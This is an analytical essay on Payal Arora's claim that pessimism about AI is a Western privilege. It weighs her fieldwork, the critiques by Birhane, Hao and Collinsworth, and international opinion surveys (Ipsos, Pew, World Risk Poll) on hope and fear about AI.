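# Payal Arora's critique of Western pessimism about AI and technology

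## Who Payal Arora is and what she argues

Payal Arora is a digital anthropologist who studies how people use digital tools in daily life and what those tools mean to them. She is Professor of Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, and she co-founded the Inclusive AI Lab, which works on AI for users outside the West, and FemLab, a feminist initiative on the future of work. She also advises companies, including Google, Adobe, Spotify and KPMG, according to a lecture notice, Leiden University's *Payal Arora* (2026). For two decades she has done fieldwork in the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. She also calls these countries the "majority world", and sometimes includes China and the Gulf states. Her best-known claim is that the West despairs about digital technology while most of the world's young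 people are hopeful about it. By "the West" she mainly means Europe and North America, especially their universities, media and policy bodies.

Her book *The Next Billion Users* (Harvard University Press, 2019) grew partly out of her work, before her academic career, on projects whose funders wanted to see children using computer kiosks to learn chemistry and mathematics. In a 2025 Global Development Institute podcast, she recalled that the children were mostly playing games. She says she was complicit in giving the funders the story they paid for. In the book she admitted this and argued that people in poorer countries go online for much the same reasons as anyone else, chiefly fun and company. She had no large-scale figures for this until the Indian telecom firm Jio looked at what its customers did with their data. By her account, they used it mostly for astrology, Bollywood, cricket and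 devotion.

In *From Pessimism to Promise* (MIT Press, 2024), Arora shifted her focus from the users to the people who worry on their behalf. She makes her case most briefly in *The privilege of pessimism* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Dialogues on Digital Society*.

### The argument

Arora starts with "pessimism paralysis", her term for despair about digital technology combined with a sense that nobody can do anything about it. In the podcast, she described Western academics, campaigners and policymakers who keep reading that AI threatens democracy and mental health. She said they still use Google and WhatsApp because they have relatives abroad and work to finish, and then feel guilty about the water these services use and the data they collect.

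Elsewhere, Arora finds the opposite mood, a "contagion of hope" among young people, most of whom live in the Global South and came online quickly once phones and data plans got cheap. She describes their gains modestly, as "a little more freedom" to find pleasure, leisure and room for self-actualization despite surveillance and control.

Arora says this hope is informed. In *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, she calls such users "rational optimists", people who see AI as a new tool against old problems such as corruption and joblessness. In *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, an interview with the development magazine D+C, she defends the word "rational" partly by arguing that a child whose parents cannot help with homework or pay for a tutor is better off with a chatbot that sometimes makes things up than with nothing. This is a factual claim that researchers could test, since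 a tutor that teaches errors may be worse than none.

She also offers a different kind of defence in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Payal Arora*, where she says that people who want control of their future see "no choice but to be hopeful". This gives them a reason to act as if things can improve, but it isn't evidence that things will improve, because people with no choice but to hope would do so whether or not the technology justified it.

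This leads to the line she repeats most, "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair." In the commentary she concludes that there is a "moral imperative to hope", because a shared belief can help turn technology towards social flourishing. On her website she writes instead of a moral imperative "to design with hope". A duty to design is easier to defend, because a ministry or a company can carry it out, whereas few people can hope on command. It also doesn't depend on everyone's mood, since a pessimistic engineer can still build a good form for reporting deepfakes.

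Arora's argument that pessimism leads to paralysis rests on a premise about motivation. In the abstract of *From Pessimism to Promise*, her 2024 keynote at the re:publica conference in Berlin, she wrote that "Negativity does not inspire change." The philosopher Mara van der Lugt (2025) denies this in *Hopeful pessimism*. She argues that people should avoid fatalism or self-serving resignation, but that a pessimist can strive for a better world without expecting to succeed. If van der Lugt is right, Arora has a good case against paralysis but a much weaker one against pessimism.

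### Why the moods differ

Arora rejects two common explanations of the contrast. The first, which many Westerners assume, is that people in poorer countries are behind and will turn gloomy once they have lived with the same tools for as long. In the podcast, she answers with examples of places that have overtaken the West. China had WeChat, the all-purpose app that Elon Musk wants X to become, a decade ago. East Asia leads in payment technology, and the European Union is studying the India Stack, India's public system for digital identity and payments. These examples show what Chinese firms and the Indian state have built, but they are weaker evidence about whether a teenager in rural Rajasthan will sour on a phone after ten years with it. China is her strongest example, because people there have used such services heavily for a long time and still report high hopes for AI.

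The other explanation is that these users are naive or poorly educated. Arora replies that they are closest to the harm, as workers whom AI may replace early and as women who suffer a disproportionate share of online abuse. But being close to a harm is not quite the same as understanding it. She gave better evidence that users weigh the risks in *'Fear is a privilege'*, an interview with Heba Abdelsattar (2025) for the Egyptian site Ahram Online. She said that many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and misogyny, and called their reluctance "a rational response to unsafe digital environments". This also means that some people in the countries whose optimism she reports have weighed the risks and decided against going online.

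Arora attributes the difference in outlook partly to age. In May 2024 she told Zora Siebert, in *3 Questions on what a positive digital future could look like*, that Europeans are an ageing population prone to nostalgia, while more than half the people in South Asian and sub-Saharan countries are under 25. She also points to what people stand to lose, telling Abdelsattar that Westerners are tired and have much to protect, whereas "when your baseline is struggle, progress feels real". Both points are plausible explanations of mood, but neither shows whose judgement of the technology is better. A retired Dutch teacher and a Kenyan student may disagree about a chatbot because of their ages, and one of them may still be right about it.

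Arora also argues that where the state bars women from school or makes homosexuality a crime, the internet may be the freest place a person has, and people compare technology companies with their own rulers. In support, she cites the small share of countries that are liberal democracies, which she put at under 7% to Siebert and under 14% to Abdelsattar eighteen months later. Her point holds with either figure, but the discrepancy makes the statistic unreliable.

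Arora also criticizes what academia rewards. She says in the podcast that students come to her with data on Vietnamese creative workers that does not fit the theories their field expects. She names surveillance capitalism, the thesis that companies profit by harvesting records of people's behaviour, and data colonialism, the thesis that they take data and labour from poorer countries much as empires took land and resources. The students feel pressure to leave out whatever does not fit so that they look rigorous and get published. Arora calls this manufacturing data by eliminating it. She adds that stark claims attract citations and big grants. Some leading academics have "unfriended" her for saying such things.

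This is one professor's testimony, not backed by a count of papers or grants, and her own career complicates it. The funders of the kiosk projects were paying for uplift, which encouraged researchers to give optimistic accounts. A sceptic could ask whether having technology companies as clients influences Arora in the same way. Such incentives are a good reason to look for missing evidence on either side, but they don't establish what that evidence would show.

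### What she concedes, and whom she attacks

Arora concedes several points to her opponents. She told Siebert that Europeans "do indeed have reason for concern", because after decades of peace and liberal democracy, deepfakes could now weaken their trust in each other and in institutions. She said AI can help with large problems "with the right guardrails". She told D+C that AI tools must not prey on children, that deepfake abuse must be addressed, and that chatbots help queer people in hostile countries only if their data is safe. With Abdelsattar, she stressed that women face disproportionate harm online, and that caste, religion and race multiply it. In *Between Fear and Promise*, an interview for the University of Padua's magazine Il Bo Live, she added that young people who want access also demand accountability and do not want a world where "anything goes".

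Arora told D+C that the trouble with social media and AI is "the hyper-concentration of power in very few hands", in companies that do not act in the public interest and that nobody can properly hold to account. Yet she told Abdelsattar that Big Tech is the only force strong enough to hold governments to account, because a company with that much money can refuse a state's order to remove content. But a company that rich can also defy a regulator, and nothing obliges it to side with users when a government offers it a market. Her partial answer, in the podcast, is that a company that holds almost all of a market has become a public space, so the public may make demands of it.

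Arora identifies different pessimists on different occasions. In the podcast they are mostly humanities scholars, and on her website they are the writers of bleak headlines. In *A Tech-Optimist Global South* they include billionaires with luxury bunkers, self-declared Marxists, and repentant technologists such as Chris Messina, who invented the hashtag and spoke at conferences about regretting it. When she asked a conference room of these Marxists, all of them used Microsoft, Apple, Google or Meta. To D+C she spoke of well-off people who detox because they own five devices, and of academics and futurists who make a living by selling doom. The notes to a podcast, *Digital Optimism with Payal Arora*, add European regulators. She finds Europe's digital strategy paternalistic and too reliant on laws such as the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and thinks Europe should be building public services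 that people want to use.

Arora's diagnosis of paralysis fits some of these people better than others. Someone who despairs and keeps scrolling may well be paralyzed, but a legislature that passes an AI Act is not, and neither are the students who, in Arora's words, want to "blow up the table". She may think their remedies are bad, and she says that regulators think too much in terms of bans, but that is a disagreement about policy, which a theory of despair does little to settle.

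### Is pessimism a privilege?

The slogan is less convincing than it sounds as a claim about who is pessimistic. Utrecht University's *Event Recap* of her book launch explains the slogan by pointing to the West's relative wealth and stability. But Arora told Siebert that pessimism is growing especially in Southern and Eastern Europe, which are not the richest parts of the continent. In her own essay, she also mentions younger American Democrats who have lost faith in social mobility and see AI as one more system that deepens inequality. These people seem to despair because their prospects are poor.

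Pessimism about AI also exists outside the West. In *Apocalypse Now and Then*, the Indian novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) describes AI as a force that is locking people out of language and replacing the joy of intellectual work with something "closed, mordant and mechanical". Her view is a counterexample to the simple idea that only the West despairs about AI, though not to a claim about class, since Roy is world-famous.

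Even if the claim were true of every pessimist, it would not show that pessimism is mistaken, because people's comfort doesn't determine whether they are right about a danger or a remedy. But comfort can distort attention. Someone with a family doctor and a good school nearby may never notice how useful a chatbot is to a person who has neither. The slogan's best point is probably a moral one. If Western worry leads companies or governments to withdraw a tool, the loss falls mostly on people who have no substitute. Arora came close to saying this in the announcement of a Vienna talk, the Angewandte Interdisciplinary Lab's *Pessimism Is a Privilege* (2026), where she called pessimism paralysis a luxury of people "who can afford to opt out".

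Josh Collinsworth (2025) uses the same reasoning against optimism in *AI optimism is a class privilege*. He is a web developer who uses AI a little and dislikes most of what it does. He wondered why colleagues he respected were so much keener than he was, and concluded that they see themselves as the ones who will benefit "and not as the ones it might cost". He argues that an optimist must feel safe from layoffs, which rules out most juniors and contractors, along with the illustrators and writers whose work went into the models without their consent. Optimists must also trust that the data centre will go up in somebody else's neighbourhood, and that nobody will make deepfake pornography of their daughter. Collinsworth had a newborn daughter when he finished the piece. He admits to "substantial privileges" and grants that AI has good uses, including one that helps with his colour vision.

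Collinsworth and Arora have different people in mind. His optimists are secure professionals in the software industry, while hers are refugees, home-based traders and first-generation students. Each offers a counterexample to the other's slogan. Arora's refugees are hopeful without being safe, and Collinsworth's junior programmers are afraid because they are vulnerable, so neither optimism nor pessimism requires privilege. That leaves the question of who gains from a particular use of AI, who loses, and whether those who lose had any say.

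### Hope within critical scholarship

Anuradha Ganapathy, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester who also hosted the podcast, offers careful support for Arora's complaint about universities in an essay for the Global Development Institute's blog. She asks whether critique can include hope. Drawing on the literary scholar Rita Felski, she argues that Western academics tend to count criticism as rigorous only when it is negative. Researchers learn to expose hidden motives, but they have few methods and little vocabulary for studying pleasure or improvement. She retells a case from Arora's book in which a researcher looked for oppression on social media and despaired when they found joy.

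Ganapathy describes herself as a proud contributor to the negative tradition, and she states the harms more harshly than Arora usually does. She writes that digital technologies have damaged people and the planet through processes that their makers steer "to consolidate power", sometimes with life-and-death consequences for vulnerable people. She wants scholars to keep saying so and also to study what works. One of her examples is an Indigenous community in the Peruvian Andes that runs its own innovation projects on the principle of *Buen Vivir*, or good living. Another is Sahay's research on Indian public hospitals, in which he treats hope as a capacity that helps people engage with reality.

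Ganapathy differs from Arora on how much to demand. She sees a moral imperative to build fairer digital futures, but says nobody should impose hope on others as a burden. She also acknowledges that some colleagues will think this turn to hope is premature while the harms are growing. Her argument doesn't depend on claims about the privilege of pessimists or on surveys of optimism in the Global South.

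### Her position in 2026

When D+C asked Arora whether she still stood by her message after a year of tech oligarchs and unchecked AI systems, she answered "Absolutely." The notice for her Hans Franken Lecture at Leiden University on 16 October 2026 states both of her central claims, that hope is a moral imperative and that pessimism is a position of privilege. Her calendar also listed a keynote at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona later that month. Mozilla (2026) had built that year's programme around a complaint about technology that feels "increasingly centralized, extractive, and controlled", so she was not choosing only audiences likely to agree with her.

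Her emphasis has shifted, though. In 2024 she spoke mostly of self-actualization. For Vienna in March 2026 she described AI as a tool for survival, listing flood alerts, health diagnostics and women's safety systems. The Leiden title, "Governing AI Beyond Fear in an Unequal World", put governance at the centre for an audience of lawyers. With D+C she called India's and Europe's efforts to depend less on American companies "urgent and overdue". But she criticised both for focusing on infrastructure and paying little attention to its intended users, who will go back to commercial tools if the public ones are clumsy. She has been finding the same fault in technology projects since the kiosks.

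## Fieldwork on what users gain and what AI costs them

Most of the fieldwork behind Arora's optimism concerns phones and social media, and her best-documented study of users ended eleven months before ChatGPT came out. *The Digital Leisure Divide and the Forcibly Displaced* (2023), a report by Arora, Alencar and colleagues for UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, describes the study. Arora has called the project "yearlong", though the fieldwork ran from late September to late December 2021, in two shelters for Venezuelans in Boa Vista, northern Brazil. The team interviewed 15 people, held a focus group with seven, mapped the social media habits of 11 and ran a one-week video workshop for 12. All the participants were adults, and the charities managing the shelters helped find them.

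### Phones and social media

Aid agencies usually ask refugees how they use phones for work, health or schooling. In Boa Vista, people mostly talked about music, messages and videos. Music was the favourite, partly because it uses little data and memory. Andrea, 42, sat every day in the barbershop where her son-in-law worked, because the owner had given her the wifi password. Hugo, 19, borrowed a friend's phone and hoped to become an influencer. But when the researchers asked what people would do with unlimited data, practical aims came up often. Yuli, 20, said she would look for apps that pay people to watch videos, such as one her brother had used, which paid one Brazilian real (about 20 US cents) for every 100 points.

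The interviews also revealed harm that a survey would miss if it asked only whether a household had a phone. Arora and colleagues sorted phone sharing into five arrangements, from co-owning, where everyone has equal rights to the device, to "coercive lending", where the owner uses it to control someone else. After someone stole Estela's phone, she used her partner's, and he took it away because he knew she needed it for messages from her daughters' school.

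Arora later drew on this project in her essay on the tech-optimist Global South. She tells the story of Lucía, who went to Brazil for medical care and dreamed of making videos about her five operations, and concludes that AI-assisted tools help refugees like her script and edit their stories. None of the apps that participants listed in 2021 was a chatbot. The fieldwork shows that some refugees wanted to tell their stories, but a new study would have to test whether AI helps them do it. The 12 people in the workshop, "How to be an influencer", may also have been keener on making videos than their neighbours.

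Her best-known story from Bangladesh is less well documented. On the Global Development Institute podcast, she described women who began selling saris on Facebook Live when the pandemic pushed their trade online. Strangers praised their clothes and sales talk and asked for advice on jewellery. Arora says the women grew more confident and gained some power at home. She also says that her team studied hundreds of young people in countries including Kenya, India and Bangladesh, some of whom made a living selling pickles on TikTok to emigrants. She did not say how the team chose them or how many earned a living. The selection matters because sellers who lost money have probably stopped selling online, leaving researchers to find mainly those who are doing well.

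In *Optimism and Opportunity in the Global South*, an interview with the software-testing company Applause, Arora said that almost two years of research on ride-hailing in India had found that one of the biggest obstacles to recruiting women was that drivers' maps did not show toilets. The women also wanted ratings for safety and cleanliness. Arora calls this an easy fix, though she grants that it was not the only obstacle.

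Pallavi Bansal's *AI Design of Ride-hailing Platforms* (2023) appeared in a book that Arora co-edited. Bansal interviewed four platform managers, an AI developer and four drivers, only two of them women, between July 2021 and January 2022. One of the women, a former driver for the Indian company Ola, said passengers sometimes refused to let her stop for the toilet. She then had to end the trip, and she believed these passengers gave her low ratings.

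Other evidence supports Arora on toilets but suggests they are one barrier among several. A woman who drives an auto-rickshaw near Hyderabad told The Independent that the lack of public toilets was a main reason so few women did the job. However, *Platform-based transport no easy gig for women* (Panicker, 2025) summarizes a report on five South Asian countries that puts threats to physical safety first, above all sexual violence by customers and colleagues. Panicker adds that women make up less than 1% of India's ride-hailing and delivery drivers.

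These studies are good at explaining why someone values a tool or gives it up. They cannot show how common that experience is, and they are weak at detecting harms that users cannot see, such as what a company does with their data. Arora accepts part of this criticism. She said on the podcast that researchers learn what is happening from numbers and why from fieldwork, and that every method reveals only "a slice of the pie".

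Her own history is a reason to want both. She helped produce misleading kiosk findings for funders, which she now calls a "poverty porn narrative". She regards Jio's data on leisure use as confirming what she concluded from fieldwork a decade earlier. The company had a commercial reason to get the answer right, which makes its finding more credible. But data traffic is a poor measure of what matters to people, because streaming a cricket match uses far more data than sending a message about a job. Arora and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2019 assessment of Venezuelan refugees and migrants in the Americas, in which 93% of respondents used mobile services to talk to friends and family.

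### The AI tools she cites

Arora's examples of people using AI are newer and less detailed. She told Abdelsattar about single mothers in the Philippines who make AI-generated short films while their children sleep, and Indigenous artists in Ecuador who train datasets on their own imagery to counter stereotypes. Lonely migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates talk to AI companions after work. She has also found people asking chatbots how to handle a quarrel with a husband who would never see a counsellor. A debate about office jobs would miss these uses, but the examples don't show whether the marriages improved or the workers became less lonely.

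Her essay describes tools already in use largely from other people's accounts. Her source for an AI diagnostic kit in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, is an entry in an online catalogue of digital tools. She cites a "success stories" page by FloodTags for flood alerts in the Philippines, and FloodTags is the company that makes the system.

Her largest example is better supported. Arora writes that an AI tool predicted India's monsoon rains up to 30 days ahead, "helping 38 million farmers decide what and when to plant". Farmers who sow just before a dry spell can lose their seed. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a news agency report on the minister's written answer to parliament, the government sent text messages to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states. So Arora's number is right, but it counts everyone who was sent a forecast, whether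 or not they used it. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. If that range held in all 13 states, roughly 12 to 20 million farmers acted on the messages.

The forecast was an achievement, as forecasters had been trying to predict the monsoon that far ahead for at least 150 years. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), a paper by researchers who helped select the forecast, describes how they tested how well six AI weather models predicted when continuous rain would begin in each area. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* explains that the team combined the two best models, one from Google and one from Europe's weather centre, with India's historical rainfall records. In 2025 the system correctly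 predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*.

How much farmers gained is less certain. In the same Precision Development article, the economist Michael Kremer estimates that the forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Kremer is a Nobel laureate, but he co-founded Precision Development, which helped prepare the messages. The benchmarking paper cites evidence that farmers can benefit from such forecasts, so a gain is likely. Measuring it for 2025 would require comparing the harvests or incomes of farmers who got the texts with those of similar farmers who did not.

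The case also complicates Arora's view of who holds people back. India's agriculture ministry led the project and sent the messages through its own system. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) credits the government weather service with publishing 125 years of rain-gauge data. Google supplied an important model, but its forecasts would have reached few farmers without a competent government.

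### Who pays for it

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, wants governments to demand this kind of proof. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, she attacked "AI for good". She argues that hunger and violence against women persist for lack of political will, which software cannot supply. AI systems also learn from data that reflects existing inequality, and companies can use the good works they advertise to deflect criticism of their environmental damage or role in war. She worries about African governments that expect AI to "leapfrog" the continent into prosperity but give little thought to freedom of speech or movement.

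Birhane's demand for evidence applies to her own forecasts too. She calls it a "suspicion" that AI is slowly altering the social fabric in favour of the rich, and says people will have to wait and see. Her proposal to fund small groups that build technology for their own communities is close to Arora's practice. Arora told Abdelsattar that poorer countries should guard their data "like gold" and stop giving it away as supposed philanthropy.

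The journalist Karen Hao goes further in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which likens companies such as OpenAI to empires. In a webinar reported in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom*, she said these companies take resources that are not theirs, exploit labour and monopolize the production of knowledge, and justify this by claiming to be the good empire in a race against a bad one. In Kenya, Hao met workers who had labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for what became ChatGPT. Some earned less than $2 an hour. The workers wanted the work to become a decent job, with stable pay, training and healthcare, but Hao says this almost never happens. Her reporting shows that people did this work on these terms but, like Arora's interviews, can't show how typical they were.

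Arora grants that technology firms depend on data from the Global South. But she told Abdelsattar that calling this colonialism "oversimplifies the issue", because local elites take part, as Indian maharajas once did with the East India Company. She added that cheaper Chinese and open-source models are already spreading power more widely. She also said that many people see their own governments as a bigger obstacle than Big Tech, which at least lays undersea cables that African states have failed to provide. *Geography of digital hope* (Arora and He, 2025) proposes "algorithms of aspiration" as a counterpart to the critics' phrase "algorithms of oppression".

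The point about elites is historically sound, but it does little to weaken the thesis of data colonialism, since the East India Company was still a colonial power when maharajas helped it. It does affect the remedy. If a ministry profits from a bad deal with a foreign company, giving that ministry control of the data may not help the people who produced it. Her claim about trust would explain why users welcome the companies, but she cites no survey to show that the "average African" is happy to have them. Even if she is right, people can prefer a company to a corrupt government and still get a poor deal from it.

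Much of this dispute is between people who have interviewed different groups. Arora mostly talks to users, such as the mother in Manila with a film to finish, while Hao talks to the workers who make the product safe for those users. Both can be right about the same chatbot, because the mother's enthusiasm isn't evidence of whether the moderator in Nairobi can pay for a doctor. Raising the moderator's pay wouldn't require taking the tool away from the mother. Both writers could endorse the monsoon forecast, because Hao wants investment to move from general-purpose chatbots to cheaper systems built for one task.

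Some people belong to both groups. The drivers Bansal interviewed find customers through an app whose algorithms also manage the drivers. One driver earned a bonus of 150 rupees, about $2, for completing 20 rides in 24 hours. A manager said his company checked drivers' locations every two or three seconds, partly to catch those who faked their position. Bansal recommends a guaranteed minimum number of rides and an explanation of how the app allocates them. Her chapter shows that research from Arora's circle can be as critical of platforms as Birhane is.

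### Freedom compared with what

Arora's comparison of the internet with the rest of a person's life is most convincing for women in Afghanistan, who may be able to speak freely only online, and for gay people in Uganda who find a community online. Arora is right that telling either group to give up Big Tech for the sake of privacy would be cruel.

Her argument works well against withdrawing a service, but it is a much weaker defence of how a company runs it, because almost any service looks liberating compared with life under the Taliban. A woman in Kabul may be freer on a social network than in the street and still be in danger if it exposes her contacts. It is more useful to judge the company by comparing its service with a safer version of the same service. In Boa Vista, Estela borrowed her partner's phone, which connected her to her daughters' school but also gave him a way to control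 her.

Arora's count of countries that criminalize homosexuality changes between interviews, as does her figure for the share of liberal democracies. On the podcast she put the count at about 67, which is about a third of the UN's 193 members, but she told Applause that a majority of the world's countries criminalize it. Her argument doesn't depend on a majority, because a gay Ugandan faces the same danger however many other countries have such laws.

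### Working with Google on deepfake abuse

Of Arora's fieldwork on AI, the study with the clearest published method is about harm. *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) examines sexual images made or spread without women's consent in Mexico. Between February and September 2025, the team interviewed six survivors and six lawyers, activists and academics, and consulted two other experts. Only two of the survivors had suffered AI-made deepfakes. The other four had suffered older kinds of image abuse, which recommendation algorithms had made worse.

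According to the paper, AI makes such abuse harder to stop. Platforms usually block copies of a known abusive image by matching its digital fingerprint, called a hash. But a generator can turn an ordinary public photograph into endless new versions, each with a different hash. Mexico criminalized digital sexual violence in 2021, but about 95% of the 3,205 investigations opened in Mexico City between 2020 and 2024 never reached a judge. Prosecutors advised one survivor to stop posting pictures of her body. One possible improvement is that a woman who never took an intimate photograph may blame herself less and be more willing to report the abuse.

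Feminist groups in Mexico have responded with their own AI, a WhatsApp chatbot called OlimpIA. It offers emotional support and legal guidance and refers women to local advocates. Human experts regularly check its answers. OlimpIA comes close to the community-built technology that Birhane wants governments to support. The paper describes its design and includes a survivor's praise for the wider support network, but it doesn't measure how many women the chatbot helped.

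On the podcast, Arora said the practical side of this work is helping teams at Google improve how people report such images. A traumatized woman often goes to a local women's group first, and its staff then struggle with Google's forms. Some women stop halfway because the form calls them "victim-survivors", a label they reject. Google also can't delete everything sexual, because most intimate material is consensual. Arora's example is newly married Bangladeshi couples who live apart because the husband works in the Gulf. She argues that people inside these companies want to fix such problems and that academics who refuse to work with them leave the forms as they are.

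Google funded the Mexican fieldwork through an "unrestricted academic award," and one of the three authors, Marta Zarzycka, is a research lead there. She and Arora had also written on the same subject with Huang in *Geographies of Hope* (2026). Utrecht University's research register entry for *Next-Gen AI* lists a consultancy by Arora for Google in 2024 and 2025, on privacy in the Global South with a focus on gender safety. She was therefore advising the company while it funded her research on a closely related topic.

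Hao gives a reason to worry about such ties when she compares AI research to a climate science funded mostly by oil companies. The Mexican study was partly protected from Google's influence because researchers at Utrecht recruited the participants and did the main coding of the interviews without Google. The paper discloses this arrangement, and it concludes that companies should take over the burden of safety from survivors, which would cost platforms money. The interviewees' sharpest complaints about named companies concern Meta and Telegram, and none concerns Google, though that may only reflect where the abuse took place. *Deepfakes in the Global South*, by a separate team (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues), supports the paper's main finding. After workshops with 49 people in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh, that team also judged existing safety systems ill-equipped for deepfake abuse.

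Arora's case for reform from within depends on what her access achieves. An author inside Google might have helped outsiders see how the company handles reports, but Arora and colleagues say they could not assess platforms' moderation systems or internal decisions. To show whether the women in her study gained anything from the collaboration, Google could compare how many people abandon a report and how long removal takes before and after it adopts her advice, and publish the results.

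## Opinion surveys on hope and fear about AI

Arora cites an opinion survey as well as interviews with refugees and sari sellers, because the interviews can't show how many other people share their hopes. In her essay on the tech-optimist Global South, she reports that 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand were optimistic about AI's benefits, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

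She credits these figures to the 2023 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, but they come from the 2025 edition. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) took them from a survey of 23,685 adults in 32 countries that the polling company Ipsos ran in April and May 2024. Its passage on these figures also mentions that the 2023 edition first reported the regional gap, which may explain the wrong date.

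Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Someone can agree with that without being hopeful about AI in general. A shopkeeper in Bangkok could find translation apps useful on balance and still dread what AI will do to her son's job. The statement also doesn't specify who gets the benefits and who bears the drawbacks.

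The gap persists in newer data. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. Ipsos also asked whether AI products "make me excited". According to the data-visualization site FlowingData, 84% agreed in China and 38% in the United States, while Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia were between 77% and 80%. Arora's six figures come from a different question, so China's 83% and 84% do not form a trend.

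People in some of the most pessimistic Western countries have become more positive about AI's benefits. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 37% to 47% in Germany and from 31% to 41% in France, but only from 35% to 39% in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase in any country, while excitement rose by two points.

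### Who answers online surveys

Ipsos relies heavily on online panels. In the Netherlands a panel can represent nearly everyone, but in poorer countries it over-represents people who are urban, educated and connected. The surveys also leave out much of the world, and South Africa was the only African country in either the 2024 or the 2025 survey.

Online surveys can overstate how many people are hopeful about AI if people who are offline are less hopeful. Suppose 60% of a country's adults are online and 80% of them are hopeful, compared with 50% of offline adults. An online survey would put the share of hopeful adults at 80%, but the true national figure would be 68% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%). If only 30% of adults were online, it would be 59%. Most adults would still be hopeful in both cases.

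A second online survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, has the same weakness. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in North America and Europe. Stanford HAI cautions that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. In data on whole populations, however, people in richer countries use AI more.

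The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This supports Arora's argument, because a surplus of young graduates in the samples doesn't explain the whole gap. But such controls only adjust for differences among the people who took part, so the results still leave out the opinions of people such as farmers who have never joined an online panel.

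### Face-to-face surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that avoids much of this problem. In early 2025, interviewers spoke to people face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, and mostly by telephone in richer countries. They asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

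In the median country, 16% of respondents were mainly excited, 34% were mainly concerned, and 42% were equally excited and concerned. The share who were mainly excited did not exceed 30% in any country. The table compares these answers with the share who told Ipsos in 2024 that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Ipsos: more benefits | Pew: mainly excited | Pew: equally both | Pew: mainly concerned | Pew: no answer |
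|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 14% | 49% | 32% | 5% |
| Mexico | 70% | 13% | 47% | 35% | 6% |
| India | 62% | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% |
| Germany | 47% | 17% | 53% | 29% | 1% |
| Britain | 46% | 13% | 46% | 39% | 2% |
| Australia | 44% | 13% | 38% | 49% | 0% |
| France | 41% | 15% | 49% | 35% | 2% |
| Canada | 40% | 9% | 45% | 45% | 1% |
| United States | 39% | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
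| Netherlands | 36% | 16% | 48% | 34% | 1% |

Indonesia and the Netherlands are 44 points apart in the Ipsos survey and almost identical in Pew's. Wording probably explains part of this discrepancy. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, more so in some cultures than in others, and Pew's question doesn't present a statement to agree with. But its "equally both" answer doesn't distinguish a Dutch person who feels little either way from an Indonesian who feels strongly about both. The Pew results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on how the pollster asks, though they don't prove that there is no gap.

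The samples differ too. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited, so a survey that misses offline people will probably overstate excitement. Many people in the poorer countries also had no settled view. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 43% in Indonesia and 5% in the United States. Only 10% of Kenyans declined to say how AI made them feel, so at least 39% gave an opinion on AI knowing only the interviewer's one-sentence definition.

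The World Risk Poll, which the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation runs with Gallup, reaches many more countries. The foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025, face to face in 93 of them. In each sampled area, an interviewer starts from a fixed address and tries every third household along a set route, and a computer picks one resident aged 15 or over. The 2025 poll is less useful for this debate because the charity lists AI as a topic added in earlier waves, and its main priorities for 2025 were climate beliefs, weather and disaster warnings.

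The 2021 wave did cover AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% of people across 121 countries thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% thought it would mostly harm them. The charity found optimism in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions, nearly the opposite of what Arora describes. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may have been thinking of other machines, since the questionnaire also covered self-driving cars, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World*. The result is weak evidence of how a Kenyan student feels about chatbots now, though it does show that optimism about AI has not always been strongest among the poor.

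### Latin America, Africa and rich Asian countries

Latin America does not fit Arora's division well in the Pew data. Brazilians were about as pessimistic as Americans, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Argentina matched Britain on both measures. Ipsos found much more enthusiasm in Mexico, but recorded one of the sharpest falls in awareness, trust and excitement in Brazil between 2023 and 2024. Capstick attributes that fall mainly to declining trust that AI companies will protect personal data.

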